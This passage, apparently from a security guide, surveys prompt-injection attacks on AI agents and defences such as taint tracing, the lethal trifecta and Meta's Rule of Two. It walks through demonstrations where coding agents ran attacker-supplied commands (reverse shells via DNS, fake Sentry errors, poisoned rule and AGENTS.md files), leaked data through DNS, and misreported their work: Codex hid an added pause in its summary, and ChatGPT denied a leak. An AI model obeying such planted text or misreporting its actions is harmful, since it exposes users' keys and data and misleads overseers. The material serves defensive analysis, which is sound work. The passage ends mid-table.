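Taint tracing follows untrusted text through a system. NVIDIA defines it as marking an execution flow once it has received untrusted data, and from then on either blocking sensitive tools or requiring someone to authorize them again. Under the rule that Lynch and Harang summarize as "once tainted, always untrusted", everything downstream of the untrusted data carries the mark, including the output of any model that read it.

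At levels 1 and 2, a designer can do this on paper by marking each point where a stranger's text may enter and following the routes from there. If a route leads to a sensitive tool, the designer can often reorder a level 1 workflow so that the tool runs before the text comes in. At level 2, they can remove the route, clean the data or add an approval step.

Doing the same exercise on paper reveals little about a level 3 agent. The loop returns every result to the model, so text that enters anywhere may influence everything that follows, and the designer ends up marking the whole system. NVIDIA calls taint tracing almost intractable in the general case at this level, yet still recommends it. The advice makes sense because it concerns tracing while the agent runs, when the harness can record what the agent has read instead of predicting what it will read. If the example agent opens an issue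 comment at its second step, the harness can require approval for emails and refunds from the third step onwards.

It is hard to decide how far the mark should spread. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a method in which each model response inherits the labels of all the messages and tool descriptions the model received. The paper calls this sound but possibly too conservative. In the example agent, nearly every useful session involves text from a stranger, so the harness would ask for approval almost every time. Willison observes that people who must confirm everything soon click "yes" to everything. A more permissive method identifies which messages influenced a response and regenerates it from those alone.

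That influence is difficult to find. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) identifies three ways ordinary tracing can miss it. The model may rewrite the attacker's content so that none of the original wording remains. The content may change which tool the agent chooses without any of it appearing in the call. Or the agent may save something in memory and use it days later, in a session that contains no trace of the original source. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) similarly notes that influence can lead to unsafe behaviour even when no content is copied.

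Cai and colleagues built a tool, NeuroTaint, that examines an agent's log after a run. It checks whether the source and the later call contain content with the same meaning. If they don't, it tests whether the agent would still have made the call with the suspicious source removed or replaced. Suppose a poisoned search result contains an instruction to submit the agent's findings to an outside address. If the agent no longer contacts that address when the poisoned result is replaced with a neutral one, the poisoned result probably caused the call.

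On 400 test scenarios, NeuroTaint achieved an F1 score of 0.928, which counts both missed cases and false alarms against a perfect score of 1. FIDES, an earlier system that tracks labels along known tool routes, scored 0.522. Cai and colleagues wrote the test set around the three kinds of flow NeuroTaint was designed to find, so the gap may be smaller on other tests. NeuroTaint analyzes logs after a run ends, so it can show what led to a refund but can't prevent it.

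### Is the risk in the tools or in the autonomy?

NVIDIA argues that the risk of an agent lies mostly in its tools, while greater autonomy mainly makes the risk harder to analyse. If no tool can take a sensitive or physical action, a manipulated model can do little more than misinform people, however complex the workflow. A fixed workflow with a powerful tool can be fairly safe if untrusted text never reaches that tool. NVIDIA contrasts this view with that of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, whose scale combines tool use and complexity in a single rating.

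The separation means that an assessor can't tell from the example agent's level 3 rating how much harm it could do. Removing the refund tool would reduce that harm without changing the level.

Autonomy complicates the analysis, but it can also help the attacker. A level 3 agent chooses what to read, so it can come across text that a fixed workflow would never have opened. It can also overcome obstacles on the attacker's behalf. In an example on Lynch and Harang's slides, an agent tried to install a suspicious package under a misspelled name, received an error, corrected the name and tried again. A capable agent can respond to errors that an attacker who writes instructions in advance can't. The Google researchers whom Willison quotes take a different view from NVIDIA's, writing that highly autonomous agents with long, repeated planning present a significantly higher risk. NVIDIA is right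 that an agent without sensitive tools is fairly harmless at any level, but if two agents have the same tools, the more autonomous one gives an attacker more opportunities.

### Two quick checks

A developer deciding whether to connect one more tool may want a faster test than a full trace. Willison (2025) offers one in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. By this test, an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send the data out. A developer using the test assumes that the model will follow the attacker's text and checks only what the system allows.

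One tool can supply all three, so counting tools isn't enough. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private data. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could be sent out. People who combine tools from several sources have no vendor to make these fixes for them.

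Access to its mailbox alone gives the example agent all three parts of the trifecta. But the check covers only data theft, not harms such as a fraudulent refund or a deleted repository.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October of that year, extends the idea to these cases. It gives an agent three possible properties:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
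- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

Until prompt injection can be reliably detected and refused, an agent should have at most two of these three in a session. If a task requires all three and the agent can't start again with a fresh context, it needs supervision, such as a person who approves its actions or another reliable form of validation.

Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an invented inbox assistant that faces the attack in OWASP's scenario, a message that makes it forward private mail. The attack works because the bot reads mail from strangers (A), can open the inbox (B) and can send new messages (C). Removing any one of these properties stops it. The bot could process mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, or run in a test environment without real data, which removes B. To remove C, it could send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person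 has checked the draft. This third design still allows the hijack but prevents the bot from sending private mail to the attacker.

An agent may also move between combinations during a session. In Meta's example, it first browses the internet without access to internal systems, then permanently gives up the ability to communicate before it accesses them. But the web text remains in its context, so a hijacked agent might still damage those systems if it can write to them. C includes changing state as well as communicating, so the switch has to remove both abilities.

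### Willison's objection

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the Rule of Two because it covers changes of state, but soon objected that Meta's diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". He argued that an agent that processes untrusted input and can change state can cause harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data. He noted that adding an exception for that combination would make the rule less simple.

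Suppose the example agent could read customer email and issue refunds but couldn't open any customer records. It would have no private data to steal, so it would pass the trifecta check. It would also pass the Rule of Two if B meant only private data. Yet any customer who knew the support address could still try to get a refund they weren't owed.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, answered that B covers access to any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B, such as one in a tight sandbox, may write and communicate freely, but not with "any systems that matter" for its user's security. On this reading, the refund agent has all three properties because the firm's payment system matters, so a person should approve its refunds. Meta also changed the label on the overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk".

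This answers the objection for the refund agent but makes the check slower. Somebody must decide which systems matter, which requires knowing what each credential can reach, and working that out is a large part of the full trace. Ayzenberg's definition also covers only harm to the agent's user. One of Meta's examples is a research assistant that reads the web and fills in forms on any site but has no access to sensitive data. It satisfies the rule with A and C, but an attacker who hijacked it could still use it to flood other people's sites with spam.

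Meta says the rule doesn't address some threats, including the spread of spam, agents' own mistakes, excessive privileges and false information in an agent's answers. It says the rule should supplement least privilege, not replace it, and warns that a compliant design can still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it. It also expects the rule to suit some sought-after uses poorly, such as background processes in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective. The example agent would be such a process if the firm left it to answer customers overnight.

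## Shell access and code interpreters

A shell is a program that runs other programs in response to text commands. Developers and coding agents use shells to run tests, search files and install software. A shell alone can give an agent all three properties in Meta's rule, because the agent can use it to download text written by strangers, open private files, and change or send almost anything. A code interpreter runs code the model has written, usually in Python, and returns the output. What an attacker gains from an interpreter depends mainly on where the code runs.

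### What one command can do

The example agent's refund tool takes an order number and an amount, and its code rejects amounts above $200. The shell tool takes a whole command as its only parameter and runs it. Since one line can join several commands, a single call can read a saved key, write it to a file, send the file to a server and start a program that keeps running after the call returns. No other tool on the agent's list can do all of this, and the shell can often replace the others, such as by sending email with a saved mailbox login.

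In the example, the command runs with the full rights of the developer's account, so a hijacked agent can open the developer's other projects as well as the one it is working on. It can also use programs in which the developer is already logged in, such as a command-line client for the code host, so the attacker doesn't have to find a password. The agent still can't take actions that require something the account doesn't hold, such as an administrator's password or a confirmation on the developer's phone.

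A shell almost automatically meets two of the five conditions for an attack path, because it can do nearly anything, the model controls every parameter, and its authority covers most targets on the machine. Once the model follows the attacker's text, only a control outside the model can stop the call. If that control is a person who reads each command before approving it, the attacker needs one command that looks routine. The example agent has no such control, so the command doesn't need to look routine.

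Remote code execution (RCE) means that someone runs code of their choice on a machine from a distance. An attacker who has hijacked an agent and gains RCE no longer needs the model or instructions written in advance. A common method is a reverse shell, a program that connects from the victim's machine to the attacker's server and runs the commands the attacker types. The attacker can then see each result before choosing the next step. These commands don't pass through the model or the harness, so the model's training and the harness's permission rules can't stop them. A sandbox around the original command still helps if it also covers the programs that command starts.

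### Installing packages and running tests

A firm that considers a full shell too risky might allow its agent only two commands, one to install packages and one to run the tests. Both commands still run code that somebody else may have written.

A package is a bundle of code that other programs can use. Many package managers let a package include scripts that run during installation, for example to prepare it for a particular type of machine. These scripts run under the same account as the install command. The firm can switch them off, but the package's main code still runs when another program loads it, which often happens the next time the agent runs the tests.

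A test suite is a set of programs too. To run it, the test software loads the test files, the code they check, and configuration files that may specify other programs to run. A permission rule that checks only the name of the test command can't distinguish a harmless test from a malicious one. If the agent can also write to the repository, as the example agent can, the two permissions together amount to shell access, because a hijacked model can put the attacker's code in a test file and then run the tests.

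Willison (2026) describes how an install command exposed the coding agent Cline to attack. Its developers had set up Claude Code to sort new bug reports in their public repository. A session started whenever anyone opened an issue, the issue's title went into the prompt, and the agent could use a shell. Adnan Khan, who documented the attack, explained that a title could lead the agent to install a package chosen by the attacker. This could start a chain of steps that compromised Cline's production releases, the versions its users install. The bug-sorting agent shared the repository's automation with much more sensitive work, which made it riskier than its task suggests.

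Restricting the agent to installs and tests still makes an attack somewhat harder, because the attacker must place their code where one of those commands will run it. This is easy if the agent may install any package by name from npm's public registry, where anyone can publish, but much harder if it can install only fixed versions that the firm has reviewed. Lists of approved commands have often failed because an apparently harmless command can do more than the list's author expected. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* reported such a failure in 2025, and eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports one in Gemini CLI's execution restrictions.

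### Commands that look like part of the job

Three demonstrations from the summer of 2026 show that an attacker may need to add little to an ordinary task. In each, the agent ran the attacker's code because running it looked like a normal step in the developer's task.

Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, built a public repository for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI. In their scenario, a developer copies the repository and asks Claude Code to get the project running. The agent reads the setup notes, installs the required packages, and tries to use the program. It gets an error message that contains a command for initializing the project. When the agent runs the command, a setup script fetches text from DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses, and executes it. The attacker controls the DNS entry, which contains a reverse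 shell.

The attacker now has an interactive shell under the developer's account, while the developer sees two lines reporting a normal setup. According to Hall and Engelbrecht, the shell exposes, among other things, any keys for Anthropic, Amazon's cloud and GitHub in the developer's environment. The attacker can also add their own login key or a scheduled task to regain access after the first connection closes.

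The user asked for a working project and the agent followed the project's own directions, so little in this chain looks like a hijack. A person following the same directions could have had the same result, and criminals already rely on this. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported on malicious repositories disguised as ordinary web projects and technical tests for job applicants to get developers to run them. When an agent does the setup, the developer skips the step where they might have opened the setup script and become suspicious.

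The repository never contains the harmful command, but its setup script openly executes whatever text the DNS lookup returns, which should alarm any reviewer who reads it. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far when they claim that no scanner or human reviewer could catch the attack. The stronger point is that the attacker can replace the command at any time by editing the DNS entry, so a reviewer who checks the entry can't know what it will contain later. Hall and Engelbrecht describe one successful demonstration and give no success rate, so they show that the attack path exists but not how often it works.

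In that scenario, the attacker has to get a developer to open a repository. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack that reaches developers through Sentry, a service they already use to collect error reports from websites and apps. A site that uses Sentry normally publishes a credential called a DSN in its page code so that visitors' browsers can submit reports. Anyone who copies the DSN can submit reports too.

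Tenet's researchers sent Sentry false errors containing fix instructions that looked like Sentry's own. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the open errors, it fetched the reports through Sentry's MCP server and ran the command in the instructions. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, the command downloaded and ran a package that Tenet had placed in the public npm registry. The package ran with the developer's permissions, so a malicious one could have stolen their keys and tokens. The route resembles the example agent's path from issue comments to the shell, except that the attacker doesn't need an account.

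Tenet says more than 100 agents acted on its false errors, at organizations ranging from Fortune 500 companies to independent developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* says the researchers reported an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Tenet also counted 2,388 exposed organizations. All these figures come from Tenet, which sells security for AI agents, and the 85% rate is reported without the number of attempts.

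The 2,388 organizations had a valid DSN that would accept a false report. Such a report can harm an organization only if a coding agent reads it and can run commands. The count covers only the first of the five conditions, so it is weak evidence of how many attack paths were open. The roughly 100 agents that ran the test code are better evidence, although Tenet is the only source for both figures.

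Tenet also found that agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. CPO Magazine reports that Sentry called the problem technically impossible to fix at the root and recommended placing filtering software between its service and the agent. Sentry's claim is reasonable, because any secret used to prove that a report is genuine would be exposed in the visitor's browser. It is unclear whether criminals have used the technique.

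A developer might ask an agent to check an unfamiliar library before anyone uses it. Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute showed that this check can itself run an attacker's code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* dates their report to 8 July 2026.

Researchers took a copy of geopy, an open-source Python library for finding geographic coordinates, and added a malicious program, a script that started it, and a note in the documentation recommending the script as a security check. Then they asked Claude Code and Codex to test the library's security. Both agents ran without plugins or custom settings, in a mode where a model approves commands that seem safe and the user reviews only the rest. The agents found the note, judged the check relevant, and ran the script without asking for approval. The researchers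 had made the program look legitimate. In some runs, newer Claude models noticed a discrepancy but ran it anyway.

Khlaaf and Milanov developed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it also worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They say they repeated it "numerous times, with success" but don't report how many attempts they made or how many failed, so their success rate can't be compared with Tenet's. Their result does show that the attack could work on these versions in a standard configuration.

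A blunter attack had less success. AI Now describes a case from May in which the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, added an instruction for coding agents to delete the project's tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, while some other agents did not. Ye and colleagues suggest that models have learned to recognize familiar attacks, which would explain why this one was less successful. A recommendation to run a security check looks much less like an attack, especially when the user has just asked for a security check.

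AI Now concludes that organizations with safety-critical operations shouldn't let any agent read untrusted data if the agent can execute arbitrary code or reach critical systems. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI told Infosecurity Magazine that he agrees a model update can't remove the weakness, but he doesn't think the result counts against using AI for defence in general. He blames a setup that combines untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive environment, and relies only on a safety classifier to guard them.

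Sources disagree mainly about whether separating code execution from keys and network access is enough. AI Now argues that attackers who gain code execution could break out of a sandbox, and it cites two vulnerabilities in Claude Code's sandbox that became public in 2026. Its demonstration didn't attempt an escape, though. If the same agent had reviewed the library on a disposable machine with no keys and no network, the malicious program would still have run, but it would have had nothing to steal and no way to send data out. The attacker could still have interfered with the review, for instance by making the agent report that the library was safe.

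### Success rates on the editors of 2025

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment and provides the rates that 0DIN and AI Now don't. The experiment tested two code editors with built-in agents, Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102. Both versions date from mid-2025, so the results describe the tools of that time.

The attacks came in coding rule files, which specify the style and methods an editor's agent should use. Developers often download these files from public collections. Liu and colleagues paired each of five popular files with a real open-source project and wrote 314 malicious instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do once they are inside a system. A program inserted one instruction at a time, prompted the agent to tidy up the project according to the rules, and recorded the commands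 the agent ran. Both editors could run any command without approval.

When Cursor chose the model automatically, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. The researchers also compared editors and models on one of the projects.

| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |
| Chosen automatically | 83.4% | Not tested |

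Attacks on the same model succeeded more often in Cursor than in Copilot, by 17 percentage points for Claude and 36 for Gemini. Differences this large are unlikely to be chance with 314 attacks per combination of model and product, even though the researchers ran each attack only once. The software around the model must have made a difference, perhaps through its standing instructions or the way it presented the rule file. An assessor therefore can't apply a success rate measured in one product to the same model in another.

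Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that matched the attacker's intention, whether or not the command achieved its purpose. They checked 339 of their 2,826 results by hand and found that their automatic scoring had identified successes correctly in 99.1% of cases. About 90% of the successful attacks had fully carried out the intended action. If the same share applied to the attackers' best result, counting only those attacks would lower the success rate from 84% to roughly 75%.

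The rates also varied with the attacker's goal. In Cursor's automatic mode, 91% of attempts to gather information about the machine succeeded, compared with 68% for obtaining credentials and 56% for sending data out. The last figure is less certain because it comes from only nine instructions, each tested on five projects. Most of the instructions described an action in ordinary language and left the agent to work out the command, so an attacker who doesn't know the details of a victim's machine can rely on the agent for part of the technical work.

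The developer's request had little effect on whether attacks succeeded. In a smaller test with 20 attacks, at least 15 succeeded with each of five requests, including some that didn't mention the rule file. The attacker's wording had a much larger effect, with between 0 and 19 of 20 attacks succeeding. A test that uses a single wording can therefore make an agent seem almost immune or almost defenceless.

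These rates are probably too high for the example agent. A rule file is supposed to contain instructions, so an agent is probably more likely to follow it than a stranger's comment on a bug report. However, anyone with an account can post a comment, while an attacker has to persuade a developer to install a rule file. An important similarity is that the example agent's shell, like those of the tested editors, runs commands without approval.

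### Where a code interpreter runs

Developers add code interpreters partly because LLMs are unreliable at arithmetic. If a support worker at the example firm uploads a spreadsheet and asks for last month's refund total, the model can write a short program to add up the column. If the spreadsheet came from a customer and contains a hidden instruction that the model follows, the attacker can influence the program. What the program can reach depends on whether it runs inside the application, in a container on the user's machine, or on a provider's servers.

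The simplest design runs the model's code inside the application's own process. Python, for instance, has a built-in function that executes text as Python code. This design is convenient because the code can use data the application has already loaded, but an attacker who controls the code gets the same access. Operating systems separate processes from each other but don't separate the parts of a single process, so the code can read the keys the application uses to contact other services and send queries through an open database connection.

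If the application serves several people, its memory may contain other users' files and conversations. That can make an interpreter on a shared server more dangerous than a shell on one developer's laptop. The code can also use the application's network, which may include internal databases that outsiders can't reach. Some developers remove dangerous functions from the interpreter to protect the application, but this is a weak defence in Python because code can often recover them through ordinary objects, which contain links to other parts of the program.

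WebAssembly (Wasm) provides a firmer boundary within a process. It is a format for code that runs in a closed block of memory, usually in a web browser. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, Park's study for the security company Trend Micro, uses tests from 2024 to compare two OpenAI products. ChatGPT Canvas ran Python through Wasm in the user's browser, with a temporary file system and no access to the computer's other memory. ChatGPT Data Analyst ran Python in a container on OpenAI's servers, with a full operating system and many more programs available.

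Canvas could connect to the internet, while Data Analyst could not. A hijacker in Canvas therefore had a smaller space to work in but an easier way to send out any data the code had received. An assessor who reads that an interpreter is "sandboxed" still has to ask about its file access and network access separately.

A container on the user's machine is a group of processes with a separate view of the file system and network. It shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. Code inside the container can open only the folders the developer has made available, so it normally can't read keys saved elsewhere on the disk. A developer who shares the whole home folder to save time loses most of that protection.

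Code that an agent runs in a container can read any credentials the developer has passed into the container, such as a token for downloading private packages. It can also use the network, which is open by default in Docker, the most widely used container software. The agent usually needs permission to change the project's folder, so it may alter files that other programs later run outside the container. Some developers also give a container access to the interface that controls Docker itself, for instance so that the agent can start test databases. Code inside can then start another container with access to the computer's whole disk.

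AI Now installed its agents on a Linux system or in a container. If an agent runs the malicious program in a container, the attacker can execute code there. They must then find something valuable inside or a flaw that lets them escape, unless the container is badly configured, in which case they may already have access to what they wanted.

### Uploaded files in a remote sandbox

A provider's remote sandbox keeps the code off the user's machine, so a hijacker can't search the user's disk. In ChatGPT Data Analyst, as Park describes it, a conversation that needed the interpreter started a Docker container on OpenAI's servers. The container's data folder held the user's uploads and the files the model created. The model could also write anything from the conversation into its code. Park regards this user data as the main target, because the sandbox itself doesn't usually hold anything sensitive.

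An attacker can damage that data without sending it anywhere. In Park's demonstration, an injected instruction started a background program that watched the data folder and replaced every link in Word and Excel files with one chosen by the attacker. The user later downloaded what looked like their own document. If they shared it, colleagues might trust the altered links because the document came from someone they knew. Blocking network access wouldn't have prevented this, because the user downloaded the altered file themselves.

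The program stopped when the provider reset the sandbox at the end of the session, but Park notes that sessions could last several hours. At the example firm, a support worker might upload a customer's spreadsheet in the morning and an unrelated price list in the same conversation that afternoon. The spreadsheet could then lead to false links in the price list. Starting a new session for each customer's files would prevent this.

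Park also found that an Excel file with a specially prepared link made ChatGPT fail with a generic error message in June 2024. In December the same file still produced an error, but the service handled it. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* presents the June failure as a security flaw that OpenAI had patched. He saw only an error message and inferred the rest from the likely design of the system. The test suggests that uploaded files can disturb the service's own software, but it doesn't show that an attacker could run code there.

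Some hosted agents let users control network access. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* describes the options OpenAI added to its cloud version of Codex in June 2025. Internet access was off by default, and users could allow all addresses, their own list, or a set of common package sources. If a user allowed all addresses, an attacker could hijack Codex with text in a GitHub issue and make it send code or secrets to any server.

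A remote sandbox may hold credentials too. Companies that build their own agents can rent a code interpreter from a cloud provider and give it an identity with rights in their account. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers one as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore automatically created identities with broad privileges across the customer's account. A company that accepted those defaults would have given its agent access to much of its cloud account.

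### A leak through a blocked network

Sandboxed code may be able to leak data even when the provider blocks internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel in the Code Execution Runtime* (2026) documents a leak from ChatGPT's interpreter through DNS. OpenAI had blocked direct connections to outside servers, but programs in the sandbox could still look up domain names. A lookup passes through a chain of servers that may end at one run by the domain's owner. If the code puts private data into the name it looks up, the owner receives that data without the sandbox connecting to them directly.

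The attacker first had to get instructions into the conversation, and Check Point described two ways this could happen. A user might paste in a prompt from a website that promised better results or free premium features, or might open a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT configured by someone else. From then on, each new message could leak. The attacker could receive the user's words, text from uploaded files, or the model's summaries, which may be more valuable than the full documents.

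In one demonstration, a custom GPT posed as a personal doctor. The user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the GPT gave a normal-looking assessment. The patient's name and the assessment also went to the researchers' server. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. The user was never asked to approve the transfer, because the approval step covered only recognized ways of sending data to outside services and the system treated the interpreter as unable to send anything.

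The channel worked in both directions, so the researchers could also open a remote shell inside the sandbox. The commands they sent through it bypassed the model and the checks on its output. The shell gave them control over the temporary sandbox but not over the user's computer.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the problem internally. It completed the fix on 20 February 2026, more than a month before Check Point published. Check Point's report describes demonstrations and no thefts from real users. In both scenarios, the attacker's text arrived as the user's own message or as the GPT's configuration, so models had more reason to follow it than text hidden in a stranger's document.

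AgentCore had a similar gap around the same time. BeyondTrust (2026) reported on 16 March that the interpreter's "Sandbox" network mode allowed DNS queries, although AWS had originally advertised complete isolation. In this case the instructions could come from a file, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, and an attacker could retrieve data from the customer's cloud resources. That made the AWS case more like the example firm's spreadsheet, and potentially more damaging because the interpreter's identity had rights outside the session.

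BeyondTrust updated its report on 22 April to say that AWS had closed the DNS route. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* describes another channel out of the same interpreter, through AWS's file storage service, S3. A provider may have good reasons to let a sandbox contact the provider's own storage service, but attackers can rent space there too. An assessor should therefore run a few harmless tests from inside the interpreter, including a DNS lookup and an upload to a storage account the firm controls, and check what arrives at the other end.

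### What the attacker still needs

The table assumes that the model has already followed the attacker's instructions. It describes typical configurations, which the assessor should check against the one in use.

| Setting | Files and session data in reach | Credentials in reach | Network in reach | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell on the user's machine | Everything the account can open | Saved keys and tokens, and programs that are already logged in | Everything the machine can contact | One command that looks routine, or any command if nothing checks them |
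| Interpreter in the application's own process | The application's files and memory, possibly including other users' data | The application's keys and open database connections | Everything the application can contact, often including internal services | Code that runs in the application's language and gets around any functions the developer removed |
| Interpreter in a container on the user's machine | Shared folders and files created in the session | Only those the developer passed in, unless a shared folder contains more | Usually open unless the developer restricts it | Something valuable inside the container, a file that someone will later run outside it, or a flaw or setting that allows an escape |
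| Interpreter in a provider's remote sandbox | Uploaded files, files created in the session, and conversation text the model puts into the code | Often none in a chat service, but possibly a cloud identity in a company's own agent | Often blocked or limited, although DNS or the provider's storage may remain open | Valuable data in the session and a way to send it out, or a user who will download an altered file |

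## Permission to write files

Firms that remove an agent's shell access often still let it write files, since an agent that fixes bugs has to change code. Writing a file doesn't run anything, but programs routinely read instructions from files, so a hijacked agent can put text where another program, or the agent itself, will later act on it. The attack depends on that later step and runs with the permissions of whichever program carries it out, which may be greater than the agent's.

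Based on six months of tests, NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* warns that file tools often open a route to code execution even when an agent can't run commands, because another process runs the file the agent wrote. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, written for the company Pillar Security, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) say the damage an agent can do includes "everything the agent can write that the host later trusts", where the host is the machine outside the sandbox. A sandbox around the agent therefore gives little protection if programs outside it act on the agent's files.

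| Kind of file | Who reads it | When | With what rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files that other programs execute | Shells, editors, Git, package managers, build servers | When someone opens a terminal or folder, installs packages or runs the tests | Those of the developer or the build server |
| Instruction and memory files | The agent itself, or another agent | At the start of a session, or when the agent looks something up | The tools and credentials of that later session |
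| The agent's own settings | The harness | At startup, or as soon as the file changes | Those of the harness, which also decides what the agent may do |
| The product being built | Customers' computers | After the next release | Those of the customer who runs it |

### Files that other programs execute

A startup file contains commands that a shell runs every time someone opens a terminal. A hook is a command that runs when a particular event occurs, such as saving a change in Git, and a build script turns source code into a finished program. If a hijacked agent adds a line to a developer's startup file, the line runs when the developer next opens a terminal, perhaps hours later. It runs under the developer's account, outside any sandbox around the agent.

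Other files only name a program for an editor, a coding agent or a package manager to start. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* explains that some of these programs run when a developer installs packages or runs tests. Others run when someone opens the folder or starts an agent in it, usually after a single question about whether to trust the folder.

Criminals already use such files. SafeDep traced a worm (malware that spreads by itself) called Miasma, which affected 121 repositories. In one public project, it added six files in a single change. Five existed only to start the sixth, which contained a program that steals passwords and keys. All five used the same short command, so a reviewer who opened one would have seen an ordinary-looking line of configuration, not the malware. SafeDep doesn't report that a hijacked agent wrote these files, but an agent with write access to a repository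 could. The attacker would then only need a developer to open the project.

### Pillar's seven findings

Cohen and colleagues spent several months testing Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, and on 20 July 2026 they published seven ways to bypass the agents' sandboxes or command restrictions. In four of them, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, which later caused a program outside the sandbox to run something.

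| Product | What gave way | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An extension ran a program from the project folder | Fixed, with an advisory |
| Cursor | The Git integration acted on settings in the project folder | Patched in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | A hook in the project folder ran when the agent's turn ended | Patched in version 3.0.0, with a CVE number |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a task stored in the project folder | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
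| Antigravity | The sandbox blocked only listed operations and left others open | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Codex | An approved command could do more than its name suggested | Patched in version 0.95.0, with a reward for the finders |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | A privileged background service outside the sandbox took requests from the agent | Listed as fixed, with one advisory for the three products |

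An assessor can easily miss such a file, as the hook in Cursor shows. Cohen (2026) describes it in a separate post in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*. For compatibility, Cursor also read hooks stored in the format of another agent, Claude Code, so an assessor who checked only the folder with Cursor's own settings would have found nothing wrong. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that Cursor could run those hooks without dedicated approval from the user. Cursor's own advisory rates the flaw 8.5 out of 10.

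Google considered both Antigravity findings difficult to exploit, because a developer first has to trust a repository that contains the attacker's instructions. It did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Pillar's tests don't show how difficult the attack is. For the Cursor hook, Cohen himself typed the request to write the files, so his test assumed a successful hijack. But a sandbox is meant to protect the user even when the model follows an attacker. If it fails to do so, the low probability of a hijack justifies delaying the fix but not leaving the flaw open. Pillar sells software that monitors the point where one program picks up another's files, so it benefits from attention to the problem, but the fixes from Cursor and OpenAI support most of its findings.

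### Instruction and memory files

Many coding agents load an instruction file at the start of each session, such as AGENTS.md for Codex or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. Developers use these files to record how a project works and how its code should look. Agents may also keep memory files, where they note a user's preferences or earlier decisions. An attacker who gets a sentence into one of these files no longer needs an entry channel, because the harness puts it into the context of every later session.

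NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* demonstrates this on Codex. NVIDIA's testers wrote a malicious library and a tiny program that used it to print a greeting, then asked Codex to change the greeting. Codex worked in an isolated environment without internet access, but it had to build the program, and that ran the library. The library detected that it was inside Codex and wrote an AGENTS.md file. Codex followed the file's instructions. It added a five-minute pause to the start of the program, left the greeting as it was, and submitted the change for review with a summary that didn't mention the pause.

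NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI concluded in August that it doesn't significantly raise the risk beyond what a compromised dependency (a package the project relies on) can already do, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls that a fair assessment. The assessment is fair for the demonstration, since the library was part of the finished program and its author could have put the five-minute pause in the library itself.

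The reply is weaker for packages that a project uses only during development, such as testing tools. Their code never reaches customers, but a malicious package can use the agent to change code that does. That change would remain after the firm found and removed the package.

OpenAI's 2025 reply was right about dependencies, but a year later researchers from the security company Novee reached AGENTS.md without a compromised one. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, reports that their attack on OpenAI's own repository began with a GitHub issue. Codex ran there in two passes that shared a folder. According to Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, an attacker could use the first pass to write instructions to AGENTS.md, which the second, more privileged pass loaded as trusted. OpenAI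 has since separated the passes into isolated jobs and now documents AGENTS.md as an untrusted input.

It is less clear how easily outside text can get an agent to alter these files. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, tried to do this with Claude Code and Codex early in their work and had little success, though they give no figures. They therefore placed malicious rules in the files by hand and measured what the agents did next, with ten attempts for each combination.

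| Model | Add code that reads a private key | Install an outdated package with known flaws | Recommend a particular credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
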